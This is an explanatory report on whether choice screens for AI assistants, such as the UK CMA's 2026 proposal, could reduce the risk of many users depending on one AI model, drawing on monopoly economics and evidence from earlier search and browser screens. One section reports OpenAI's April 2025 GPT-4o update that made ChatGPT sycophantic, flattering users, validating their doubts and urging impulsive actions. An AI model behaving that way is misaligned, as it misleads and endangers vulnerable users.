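# Would choice screens for AI assistants reduce dangerous model monoculture?

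## What choice screens and model monoculture are

A choice screen requires the user of a phone or browser to select a product from a list instead of being given the manufacturer's or software company's default. Regulators have used choice screens for browsers and search engines, and in September 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) proposed allowing AI assistants such as ChatGPT on Google's search choice screen. Competition regulators like these screens because they give rival companies a better chance of winning customers. The screens may also have a safety benefit, because a flaw in an AI system that most people rely on affects most people, and spreading users over several systems might limit the damage.

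### Defaults and choice screens

A default is the product that opens or answers unless the user changes a setting. Defaults are set for access points, the ways a person reaches a service, such as a search box on the home screen, a press of the home button or a voice command. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on Google's search services distinguishes system defaults, which a phone maker, network operator or browser company picks, from chosen defaults, which the user picks on a choice screen or in the settings. Google has signed expensive agreements to be the system default in other companies' products, including Apple's Safari browser.

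People rarely change a default once they have it. The CMA found that a large majority of people who use Google's Chrome browser on Android phones, iPhones and Macs have Google Search as their default. This alone is weak evidence because Google Search is popular anyway. The CMA's stronger evidence is a similar effect for Bing among users of Microsoft's Edge browser.

People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. Changing the search engine in Chrome takes four to six steps, depending on the device, and a few access points, such as Android's Circle to Search, offer no way to change it. But six steps take well under a minute, so effort cannot be the only reason. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) lists other mechanisms that economists have proposed: inertia, the mental effort of comparing options, inattention, and a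 tendency to read the default as a recommendation. The classic evidence comes from American retirement plans. When employers began enrolling workers automatically, participation rose substantially, and many workers stayed at the plan's initial contribution rate.

A choice screen replaces the default with an active choice, one the user has to make. Android phones in the EU list up to 12 search engines during set-up. Apple shows its browser list when a user first opens Safari; the first version had a "Not Now" button, which Apple later removed. A choice screen addresses inattention and effort fairly directly, because the user must stop and every option is one tap away. It does much less when people really prefer the leading product, or when they tap a name they know to get on with setting up their phone. Active choice has a mixed record elsewhere too. Akesson and colleagues cite an organ-donation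 experiment in which a compulsory yes-or-no question produced no more registrations than the usual opt-in form.

### Assistants, models and shared flaws

An AI assistant is the product people talk to, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The underlying model is the trained AI system that produces the assistant's answers. The company combines the model with an app, standing instructions and often a search engine. In its response to the CMA, OpenAI (2026) described ChatGPT as a service in which an AI model works search results into its reply.

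The distinction matters because a product's name is a poor guide to the model behind it. The model can change while the name stays the same. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. Several companies can also use the same model in their products. Apple, for example, has signed a deal to use Google's flagship language model, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute, or KGI (2026), pointed out to the CMA. Two assistants listed on a choice screen may therefore use the same model.

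Model monoculture is a state in which most users depend on one model, or on models that share the same flaws. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. The danger with AI is correlated failure, in which a single cause makes models fail many users at once and in the same way.

In one real case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 that made it noticeably more sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged safety concerns that included mental health and risky behaviour. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went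 wrong* (2025). People using Claude or Gemini did not receive the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, starting with free users. The central control that spread the flaw also let the company undo it within days, which a farmer cannot do with a blighted field, though a flaw that took months to notice would be a worse problem.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines monoculture as the tendency of models with shared components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs, so it can occur even when the models are different. Its example is a person who applies to several banks for a loan. If each bank's model wrongly rejects this applicant with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance that all *k* banks reject the applicant is *qᵏ*. With *q* at 5 percent and three banks, that is 1 in 8,000. If all three banks run the same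 model, it is still 1 in 20, so applying to more than one doesn't help. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Their error correlation, written ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Measuring ρ is contentious because, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows, the result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as independence.

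Unlike the applicant in the loan example, someone who asks a single assistant a medical question gets one try, however many other assistants exist. Model diversity changes how many other people receive the same bad answer on the same day, but it does not improve that person's answer if the models are equally good.

Model monoculture is a different problem from monopoly, in which a firm without serious rivals can raise prices, let quality slip and keep newcomers out. Ten assistants could compete fiercely on price while all licensing one model, which would be a monoculture without a monopoly in assistants. There could also be a monopoly with little monoculture, if a single company served its customers from several independently built models. The two problems often occur together, which is why a competition remedy might help with safety.

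### Two firms and one good algorithm

In the best-known formal argument about monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an accurate algorithm can do harm even without a shock, such as the disease in the farming analogy, a bug, or a sudden change in conditions.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or one from an outside vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose the algorithm ranks A first and C second, while Firm 1's recruiter ranks B first. If Firm 1 uses its recruiter and Firm 2 uses the algorithm, they hire B and A. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C. When B is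 actually better than C, the two firms together are worse off if both use the algorithm.

When firms share an algorithm, the firm that hires second is worse off because it gets the algorithm's second choice. An independent recruiter's first choice can be worth more than that, even if the recruiter is somewhat less accurate overall. The proof of this result uses two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the second. Second, a firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

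Now start with an algorithm exactly as good as a recruiter and improve it gradually. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather have its own recruiter. At some level of accuracy it becomes indifferent. Write U(H) for what a firm expects if it hires first using its recruiter, U(A,H) for what it expects if it hires second using its recruiter after a rival that used the algorithm, and U(H,H) for the same thing after a rival that used a recruiter. At the point of indifference:

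- two firms that both use the algorithm get U(H) + U(A,H) in total;
- two firms that both use recruiters get U(H) + U(H,H) in total.

By the second condition, U(H,H) is larger than U(A,H), so the two firms hire better people when both use recruiters. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the two would still hire better people without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

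The argument assumes that everyone agrees on which candidates are valuable, that there is one vendor, that the recruiters' errors are independent, and that a candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other. The effect can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the loss is about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and would have got 0.552 without it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

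Later work has mostly made the result look less alarming. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (the 2021 author is Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when firms choose their sources of advice freely, the total value of the people they hire is at least half the best attainable. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that rankings order any given pair of candidates correctly more often than not. The three call the bound reassuring, but it is only moderately so, because it still allows a loss of almost half the attainable value.

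In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan object to the independence assumption because recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and algorithms train on overlapping data. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They note that a single algorithm could average many independent rankings. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this averaging algorithm did best, separate rankings came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. It is less clear whether anyone would pay to build the averaging algorithm.

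Hiring is only a partial guide to AI assistants. The theorem's mechanism mostly doesn't apply, because one person getting an answer doesn't stop another from getting the same one, and the safety worry is largely about the shocks that Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left out. But individual and collective interests can still diverge, as they do in hiring. Each person can sensibly pick the most accurate assistant, and the result can be a monoculture. Informed choices therefore don't guarantee diversity, and a choice screen might even increase concentration if its users all picked the best product.

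### Measuring concentration

The concentration index, H, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared market shares. It equals the chance that two users picked at random use the same supplier. H is 1 with a single supplier and 0.25 with four equal suppliers. Competition authorities often square percentages instead of fractions, which puts the index on a scale up to 10,000.

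Suppose four assistants have shares of 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent, so H = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.425. Suppose also that the two largest run on the same underlying model, and that a choice screen moves 5 percent of all users from the largest to the second largest.

| Assistant | Underlying model | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 60% | 55% |
| Second | X | 20% | 25% |
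| Third | Y | 15% | 15% |
| Fourth | Z | 5% | 5% |
| **H by assistant** | | **0.425** | **0.390** |
| **H by model** | | **0.665** | **0.665** |

A competition regulator would see some progress here, but it would not reassure someone worried about correlated failure, because 80 percent of users depend on model X both before and after.

That shift of 5 percent of all users is a change of five percentage points, the difference between two shares. A percent change is relative to the starting figure, and the two are often confused in reports on choice screens. Akesson and colleagues estimate that, from 15 months after the EU required browser choice screens, Firefox had 113 percent more daily users on Apple's iOS than it would have had otherwise, and 12 percent more on Android. These are changes in Firefox's own user numbers. The study's data covered no other browser, so they can't be used to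 calculate market shares. If a product with a 1 percent share grew by 113 percent in a market of fixed size, its share would rise to 2.13 percent, a gain of 1.13 percentage points. If all of that gain came from a leader with 60 percent, H would fall by about 0.013.

### From a screen to safer AI

For a choice screen to reduce the danger from model monoculture, four things have to be true.

1. The screen moves users. A fair number of people must end up with a different assistant from the one they would have had anyway.
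2. Those users land on different underlying models, and not on another brand's version of the same one.
3. The models fail differently. Two separately built models with the same blind spot protect nobody from it.
4. The gain is larger than the cost to safety. Tougher competition could leave developers less time or money for safety work, and a larger number of assistants could be harder to test and secure.

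## What regulators have proposed for AI assistants

The CMA's proposal would add AI assistants to the screen for choosing a default search provider, which is narrower than a screen for choosing a default assistant. Someone who picked ChatGPT would get its answers when they typed into Chrome's address bar, but holding down the phone's home button would still open whichever assistant the phone already used. The EU has focused on access like the home button, without requiring a choice screen. A US court considered choice screens for search and declined to order them.

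### From designation to the September revision

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having strategic market status, which means substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance in it. The CMA can then set rules, called conduct requirements, for that company alone. It opened an investigation into Google in January 2025 and designated the company in general search and search advertising on 10 October, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. A CMA director quoted in Wraight's *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026) put Google's share of UK searches at more than 90 percent.

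In January 2026, the CMA consulted on four requirements. According to the CMA, it imposed three of them in June. One lets publishers keep their content out of Google's AI search features, and the other two cover fair ranking and data portability. The CMA held a second consultation on the fourth, which covers user choice, from 23 September to 9 October.

The January draft could have admitted some AI services, but the CMA set four conditions. A provider had to:

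- cover the full range of things people use a search engine for, by searching the web;
- give the experience people expect from a search box;
- count as a general search service in the eyes of a significant proportion of UK users;
- run and market itself with general search as a core part of the service.

An assistant that people also use to draft emails and debug code could easily have failed the last of these criteria. OpenAI complained that the criteria relied on broad and discretionary terms, and that each extra qualifier would make it harder for rivals to take part.

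Opponents of admitting assistants argued that AI services did not belong on a search screen, since the CMA had left Google's own Gemini assistant out of its general search designation. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) lists four respondents who made this argument: Guardian Media Group, two publishers' associations, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body. Two respondents added that assistants would badly handle navigational queries, in which people only want to reach a particular website. OpenAI answered that Google's search service already ran on AI models and had an AI interface.

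In May, Google strengthened OpenAI's argument by moving the conversational part of its search service to a new Gemini model and redesigning the search box. According to Rijo, the CMA cited these changes and the growing use of assistants for search as its reasons for reopening the draft. The September version has three eligibility criteria, covering general search, technical performance and security. The CMA also wants every provider on the screen to attribute publishers' content fairly and make the source easy to reach. Nobody has yet confirmed that any particular assistant would qualify.

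The CMA had not made a final decision by 5 November, when Wraight reported that it was still analysing the responses to its consultation. It had published about 30 of them on 26 October on its consultation page, *Google's general search services* (2026). It expects to decide by the end of 2026.

### How the screen would work

Under the UK plan, anyone setting up a new Android device or newly installing Chrome would see a choice screen they could not skip, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). Existing Chrome users would see it at the browser's first major update after the rule took full effect.

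Most owners of existing Android phones would not see a choice screen until they bought a new phone. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, told the CMA that the plan would leave the owners of roughly 30 million phones without a choice (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). The CMA had told participants at an earlier meeting that the screen would reach all Android devices as people replaced old ones (CMA, *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*). Google already shows a voluntary screen when people set up most new Android phones in the UK, and the CMA found that it appears on about 20 percent of Android devices in a year. At that rate, full coverage would take around five years, by which time the leading assistants may have changed.

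The screen shows up to 12 providers. If 12 or fewer qualify, all appear in random order. If more than 12 qualify, the five most popular are guaranteed places and Google picks the other seven at random. Users could still find the remaining providers in a longer list, but most probably won't look for it.

The five most popular providers appear on every screen, and the other eligible providers compete for seven randomly assigned places. A small provider's chance of appearing therefore depends heavily on how many others qualify. With 13 eligible providers, eight compete for the seven places, so each appears on 87.5 percent of screens. With 25, twenty compete, and each appears on 35 percent.

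For the first six months, Google could measure popularity by downloads from its Play Store. DuckDuckGo objects that this favours big AI apps, which people download for many purposes besides search. Citing its own data, it says that its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five. Some of that increase could reflect growing popularity, since a provider reaches the top five by becoming more popular.

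After six months, Google would rank providers by their selection rate on the screen itself. If that means selections per showing, a small provider that users like could rise in the ranking. If Google counted total selections instead, the top five would have a large advantage because, with 25 providers, each of them would be shown nearly three times as often as any other provider.

An unsure user could try a provider for at least a week, then keep it, choose another, or start a trial of another. In January the CMA had suggested about two weeks. It reasoned that people can only judge a search service by using it, and that few know much about Google's rivals.

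The CMA retreated furthest on the yearly reminder in its September version. In January it wanted to show the full screen every year, with no way to skip it, on a fixed date so that rivals could time their advertising. Google warned of user fatigue and said the screen would interrupt people in the middle of other tasks. The CMA was unimpressed at the time, estimating that each showing would take about 25 seconds of a user's time, worth about 14p. But in September it replaced the yearly screen with a small notification that users can dismiss. DuckDuckGo called the result weaker than the January plan and "significantly weaker than what Google already operates in the EU".

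Google would also review applications for the list every six months, so the maker of Gemini would decide whether ChatGPT or Claude could compete for its search box. The January draft included safeguards requiring Google to judge applicants only on the published criteria, report its reasons to the CMA, and send the CMA a copy of any rejection within five working days. OpenAI wants clearer rules and quick CMA oversight of Google's decisions.

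None of the January criteria required the listed services to run on different underlying models.

### Which searches it would change

The CMA's January draft applies the user's choice to the home screen search bar and Chrome's address bar on Android. On iPhones, iPads and computers, the choice applies only to Chrome. The table gives monthly UK searches, mostly for June 2024 to June 2025. The CMA published these figures as ranges to protect the companies' confidential data.

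| Access point | Does the choice apply? | UK searches a month |
|---|---|---|
| Search bar on the Android home screen | Yes | 1–5 billion |
| Chrome on Android | Yes | 1–5 billion |
| Chrome on iPhones and iPads | Yes | 1–5 billion |
| Chrome on computers | Yes | 1–5 billion |
| Google Search app on Android | No | 1–5 billion |
| Google Lens on Android | Not directly | Up to 500 million |
| Circle to Search on Android | No | Up to 100 million |
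| Google Assistant | No | No figure; Google expects very few |
| Apple's Safari | No | 2–3 billion |

The CMA left out the smaller Google access points because few searches go through them and switching them could be technically difficult. It also worried that fewer providers would qualify if each had to serve all of them. The exclusion is sensible for a search remedy, but it leaves out the ways people open an assistant directly, such as the voice command and the home button. At the CMA's roundtable, one publisher asked whether it had considered how effective the screen would be as assistants moved from the browser to the device.

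People also open ChatGPT or Claude directly, as an app or a website, and a default search setting doesn't affect that. The screen might still affect it indirectly, because choosing a provider on Android also installs its app. Someone who picked ChatGPT for the search bar could then also use it for advice. But the screen directly affects searches, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update caused harm mostly in personal conversations.

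### The case for and against admitting assistants

Google told the CMA that assistants fall outside the search activity covered by its designation. It also said that they could push smaller search engines off the screen and would send less traffic to publishers' websites. Google had already called some of the requirements in the January package disproportionate in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026).

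The first argument is partly legal, and the CMA did leave Gemini out of the designation. But the designation defines which of Google's activities the CMA can regulate, and it does not obviously limit which rivals people may choose instead of Google Search. ChatGPT is such a rival if people use it to search.

The second argument depends on how many providers are eligible. Assistants would displace nobody if there were 12 or fewer, but would displace small search engines quite often if there were 25. DuckDuckGo, which has no reason to help Google, makes a similar complaint about the top five places. The CMA could ease the problem by showing more names, though a longer list is harder to read on a phone.

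Google's argument about publishers also applies to its own search service, which increasingly answers questions directly. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is functionally very similar to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features in Google Search, and the CMA treats both of those features as general search. A switch to ChatGPT might still reduce publishers' traffic further. The CMA's requirement to attribute sources responds to this concern, though users may not click on even a clear link.

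CCIA also doubted the case for a screen at all, writing in its *Response to Consultation* that the rationale "seems weak". Google's own estimates suggest that cost is a minor objection. Google put the cost of the January version at around £5 million over five years, plus up to £5 million for the test-drive. Phone makers could face further costs, and Google warned that some might have to build special versions for the UK, but in January the CMA had not seen clear evidence of this.

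One respondent proposed separate screens for search engines and chatbots. *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* argues that chatbots do not provide the list of web links people expect from a search engine, and that the two products have different uses. Google's redesigned search service now leads people into conversations, which weakens the first point.

Separate screens might do more to reduce model monoculture, though. On a mixed screen, someone who wants Google for finding websites and Claude for advice can choose only one, and will probably pick Google. A second screen would let them choose an assistant as well. But that choice would need to control something, most naturally the home button or the voice command, and the CMA's search requirement covers neither.

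### The EU and US alternatives

The EU already has a law that could require a choice screen for AI assistants. Article 6(3) of its Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers, which are large platform companies designated by the European Commission, to let people change the defaults on their operating systems, virtual assistants and web browsers. Gatekeepers must also prompt people to choose a search engine, virtual assistant or browser from a list when they first use the gatekeeper's own.

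The prompt is compulsory only for services that the Commission has designated. None of the 22 services it designated in September 2023 was a virtual assistant, and neither were the two it added in 2024, Apple's iPadOS and Booking.com. A company without a designated assistant can comply with Article 6(3) by showing screens for browsers and search engines only. Designating Gemini or Siri would be the most direct route to a choice screen for assistants, because the Commission already has the power to do it.

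The European Commission has taken a different approach. On 16 July 2026 it announced two decisions on what Google must do to comply with the Act, one about Android and one about Google Search (European Commission, 2026). The Android decision is meant to let other companies' assistants work with the phone as closely as Google's do. The Commission says people will be able to call up their preferred assistant at any time, even when the display is off or the phone is in battery-saving mode. Google can no longer reserve spoken activation phrases, such as "Hey Google", for its own services. Rival assistants will also get access to data that apps store on the phone, if both the app and the user allow it.

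These measures address a problem that a choice screen would not fix. An assistant that cannot respond to a wake word or read a shared calendar is a worse product, and a user who picked it from a list might soon switch back. But equal access does little for people who have never thought about changing the assistant that came with their phone, because they would still have to hear of a rival, install it and give it permission.

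The EU measures also make it easier to use several assistants at once, because each can listen for its own activation phrase. Economists call it multi-homing when one person regularly uses several competing services. Multi-homing could matter for safety in a way that switching does not, since someone who asks two assistants the same medical question might notice when one is wrong. The UK screen, by contrast, gives the search bar to one provider at a time.

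In the US Justice Department's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta rejected the government's request for choice screens in his remedies ruling of 2 September 2025. He did bar Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. For example, Google cannot require a phone maker to carry Gemini as a condition of getting the Play Store, or forbid it to install a rival assistant as well. Mehta included AI products to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over to them.

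Google is still allowed to pay for placement. A phone maker can install ChatGPT but accept Google's money to make Gemini the default, and research on defaults suggests that most of its customers would not change it.

The UK plan has the same gap. KGI warned that unless the CMA restricted Google's payments, Google would very probably remain the default search engine in other companies' browsers and devices. It added that Google's deals for default status now extend to AI assistants. The CMA says it will consider these agreements separately, in light of the American case. For now, the UK screen would not cover Safari or the 2–3 billion searches a month made through it.

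### Competition is the aim

In its January draft, the CMA says it wants the screen to make people aware of more search providers, make them more engaged with and confident in their choice, and let them switch quickly and easily. The screen's legal basis is the Act's "open choices" objective. The Act allows conduct requirements only for fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, so the CMA could not easily impose a screen just to make the country less dependent on one AI model.

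Its September announcement focuses on innovation, competition and choice. Security appears only as a condition for getting on the list. That condition could keep out a badly protected product, but it does nothing about a flaw that several well-protected products share. The Commission gave similar reasons. When it announced the July decisions, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke of fairness, choice and privacy. The same announcement mentions "innovation and diversity", which comes closer to the monoculture argument, but diversity of suppliers is a normal goal of competition policy.

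A remedy can have benefits that its designers never intended, so this does not count against the safety case, but it does affect the design. A regulator worried about correlated failure would want to know which model each service used, and might reserve places on the choice screen for services with independently built models. It would probably start with the home button, and it would care a great deal about how many people switched.

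The CMA plans to judge the screen mainly by awareness and engagement, not switching, because someone who considers the alternatives and stays with Google may have made a good choice. By that standard, the screen could succeed without changing anyone's default. The CMA's cost-benefit assessment counts some gains from people moving to services they prefer and from stronger competition, but the main benefits it lists do not include a lower risk of failures that affect many users at once.

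The January draft would at least produce the data needed to check how people respond to the screen. Google would have to report how many devices showed it, which providers people selected, how many tried the test-drive, and how many later changed their default in the settings. The CMA also wants Google to publish each report without the confidential material.

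## What happened to market shares after choice screens

In the EU, choice screens have changed the leading product's market share by about two percentage points or less. In Russia, Google lost around ten points after a similar screen appeared, nearly all of them to one strong local rival. Both results come from natural experiments, in which researchers compare countries where a policy changed with countries where it did not.

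Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a leader's share falls by five percentage points in countries with a choice screen and by four elsewhere. The estimated effect of the screen is then one point, assuming the share would have fallen by the other four without it. This assumption is reasonable if the two groups of countries had similar trends beforehand. But the method can't separate the effect of a choice screen from that of anything else that changed in the same countries at the same time, which is a serious problem in the Russian case.

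### Microsoft's browser ballot

Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer with Windows and made it practically impossible to uninstall. In 2009 the European Commission required the company to offer a choice of browsers, and from 2010 Windows users in Europe saw a ballot screen listing rivals.

Internet Explorer then lost a lot of market share in Europe, but it was losing share almost everywhere as people moved to Firefox and Chrome. For about ten years, European officials assumed that the ballot had worked. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, used trends in other high-income countries to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the ballot. The paper's estimate is that the ballot reduced Internet Explorer's share by about 2.1 percentage points in its first year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.6. An earlier study by the same author used a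 few English-speaking countries for comparison and found an effect of roughly 1.4 to 2 points, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that opposes much of the new regulation of digital markets.

The browser ballot was in some ways an easy test for a choice screen, because Internet Explorer had a poor reputation and good alternatives were free. However, many of the people who wanted to leave Internet Explorer were already switching without the ballot, so fewer remained who might switch because of it.

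Microsoft also left the ballot out of an update to Windows 7, so about 15 million users in the EU did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The Commission fined the company €561 million for this in 2013. The omission may have weakened the ballot's later effect, but it does not explain the small effect in the first year, which ended before the omission began.

### Russia's Android remedy

In April 2017 Russia's competition authority fined Google 438 million roubles, then about €7 million, for preventing phone makers from pre-installing rivals' apps. Google also had to give up exclusivity for its apps on Android phones in Russia, stop restricting rival search engines and show users a choice screen. The screen offered Google, the Russian search engine Yandex, and Mail.ru, another Russian service. Existing phones received it in an update that April, and new phones had a version of it from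 August.

Russia's choice screen remedy reduced Google's share of mobile searches there by more than 10 percentage points, according to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025). The size of the estimate depends on the comparison countries and the period. The paper's 2023 version gave a headline figure of 7 points, with individual estimates from 7.6 to 12.2. Yandex gained almost all the share that Google lost. Its average share rose from 31 percent in the 18 months before the remedy to 40 percent in the 18 months after, and by July 2019 the two companies' shares were nearly equal.

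Politics might explain some of this, but Decarolis and colleagues found no clear link between Google's losses and surges in anti-American feeling in Russia. They also considered Ukraine's ban on Yandex in May 2017, since Ukrainians who used VPNs to get around the ban could have been counted as Russians. That could account for about one point at most.

A harder problem is that phone makers gained the right to pre-install Yandex at about the same time as users gained the choice screen. Vasquez Duque fairly objects that the Russian screen was one part of a much bigger intervention, and that some Russians may have favoured Yandex as a national champion. The ten points reflect the whole intervention, and nobody has worked out how many of them came from the screen.

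### The EU's Android search screen

In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over similar practices on Android. Google changed its licensing terms for phone makers that October, and in April 2019 it added a Play Store screen offering five search apps for download. According to the CMA, downloading one did not change the default at any access point.

A proper choice screen followed in March 2020, on new Android phones and tablets in the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It listed four search engines. Google was always one of them, and it auctioned the other three places every quarter in each country. Search companies bid the amount they would pay for each user who selected them. The three highest bidders appeared on the screen and paid the fourth-highest bid each time a user selected them.

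*Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2023) found a flaw in this design, which is that charging per selection favours the companies that earn the most from each user, even if few people want them. Suppose one search engine earns €1 from each user and 10 in 100 people would choose it, while another earns €3 from each user and only 1 in 100 would choose it. The unpopular engine can outbid the popular one by offering up to €3 per selection. If Google had charged for each appearance on the screen instead, the popular engine could have paid up to 10 cents and the unpopular one only 3 cents.

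DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Qwant and two other search companies protested in an open letter in October 2020. In September 2021 Google made the places free and began listing up to 12 providers, with the five most popular in each country at the top.

Neither version of the choice screen reduced Google's share much. Decarolis and colleagues put the fall at less than one percentage point. Estimates in the 2023 version of their paper ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the countries and years included. Bing gained about 0.08 points and DuckDuckGo about 0.03, which were increases of 27 and 33 percent over their earlier shares but small in a market where Google had 98 percent.

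The 2023 version also estimates that the screen raised Yandex's share by 1.2 percentage points. This is hard to believe, because Yandex's average share in these countries only rose from 0.13 to 0.20 percent. The estimate may partly reflect Yandex's losses in comparison countries such as Ukraine. Decarolis and colleagues estimate the effects of the paid and free screens separately in the published paper's online appendix, and Yandex's gain is no longer statistically significant there.

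The same appendix tests whether free places worked better than paid ones and finds no significant difference. Google's largest rival in each country was much more likely to appear on the free screen, but Google's share did not fall when the design changed. Ecosia and Yandex gained no more in countries where they made the top five than in countries where they didn't. Google's competitors did not consistently gain more under the free design.

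This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the data end in January 2022, five months after the places became free, and only people who set up a new phone in those months saw the new version. Even a much better screen would have been unlikely to change national market shares much in that time. DuckDuckGo may therefore be right that its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five, since that rate counts only people who see the screen, while market share also counts everyone who has never seen it.

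### Why Russia was different

Turkey is a useful third case because it changed the defaults without a choice screen. Its competition authority fined Google in 2018 and made it rewrite its contracts so that phone makers could put any company's search engine in the search bar. The table shows Google's average share of mobile searches in the 18 months before and after each remedy, using figures from Decarolis and colleagues. The comparison group is other European countries, and the last column is a simple difference-in-differences without the adjustments in the published estimates.

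| Remedy | Google before | Google after | Change | Change in comparison countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA, 2020: choice screen on new phones | 98.50% | 98.19% | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.15 points |
| Russia, 2017: choice screen and freer contracts | 67.07% | 57.99% | −9.08 | +0.69 | −9.77 points |
| Turkey, 2019: freer contracts only | 96.82% | 86.54% | −10.28 | +0.41 | −10.69 points |

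One reason for the gap between Russia and the EEA is that Android users in general saw the screen in Russia, while only people setting up new devices saw it in the EEA. Decarolis and colleagues estimated that if every Android user in the EEA had seen it, about 95% would have picked Google, compared with the roughly 98% who used it. Full coverage would therefore have reduced Google's share among Android users by around 3 percentage points, several times the actual effect but still far less than the effect in Russia.

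Another reason is that Russians always saw Google's strongest rival on the screen. In the EEA auctions, the largest rival in a country often failed to win a place. The 2023 version estimated that guaranteeing that rival a place would have lowered Google's share by 2 to 3 percentage points. But the later free screen nearly guaranteed this and Google's share didn't obviously fall, so the estimate was probably too high.

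The biggest difference is probably Yandex itself. It already had about 30 percent of mobile searches in Russia, so nearly everyone knew it and many people had used it. No search engine had that position in most of the EEA. Decarolis and colleagues set out a simple model in which a rival's share is the product of three numbers:

- *N*, the proportion of users who consider any alternative to Google, which rises when more people see a choice screen;
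- *P*, the chance that this particular rival is the alternative they consider, which depends on how well they know it;
- *Q*, the chance that they then prefer it to Google, which depends on its quality and on how many people already use it.

Because *N*, *P* and *Q* are multiplied, the result is small if any one of them is small. Suppose, for illustration, that *N* is 20 percent, *P* is 30 percent and *Q* is 10 percent. The rival then gets 0.6 percent of the market. Showing the screen to everyone might raise *N* to 100 percent, but the rival would still get only 3 percent. If people also knew the rival well and liked it, so that *P* was 90 percent and *Q* was 40 percent, it would get 36 percent. A regulator can raise *N* with a better rollout but has much less control over *P* and *Q*.

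The evidence on who gained fits this model fairly well. Decarolis and colleagues used a search engine's share on desktop computers as a measure of how well people knew it. Across the three remedies, each additional point of desktop share went with a gain of about 0.38 points on mobile. Bing was an exception, as its desktop share did not translate into mobile gains. Perhaps many people use Bing on a computer because it came with the computer, and don't want it on their phones. Neither stronger privacy protection nor being a local company predicted larger gains.

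Yandex's share of mobile searches in Turkey rose from less than 3 percent before the remedy to about 12 percent afterwards, which shows that a rival can grow quickly without being popular first. In May 2020 Yandex announced a deal to become the default search engine on phones made by Huawei, one of the largest manufacturers in the Turkish market. Google also withdrew its shopping comparison service from Turkey during this period, which made Google Search less useful. Vasquez Duque concludes that changing the default is far more effective than asking people to choose. The Turkish case supports that conclusion, although it meant that Huawei made the choice for its customers.

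Google lost about ten percentage points in both Russia and Turkey, but concentration fell much more in Turkey. The concentration index, calculated for Google and Yandex only, fell from 0.54 to 0.50 in Russia and from 0.94 to 0.76 in Turkey. The difference arises because concentration falls much more when a near-monopolist loses ten points than when a leader that already has a serious competitor does. In the EEA the index fell by about 0.006.

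### The 2024 Digital Markets Act screens

The Digital Markets Act extended choice screens from March 2024, so that they covered browsers on iPhones and Android as well as search engines in Google's products. Vasquez Duque compared EU countries with other high-income countries and found that Google Search lost 0.56 percentage points of market share and Chrome lost 1.80. Among other browsers, Firefox and Opera gained the most, at less than half a point each. Ecosia was the only search engine with a clear gain, which was less than a hundredth of a point.

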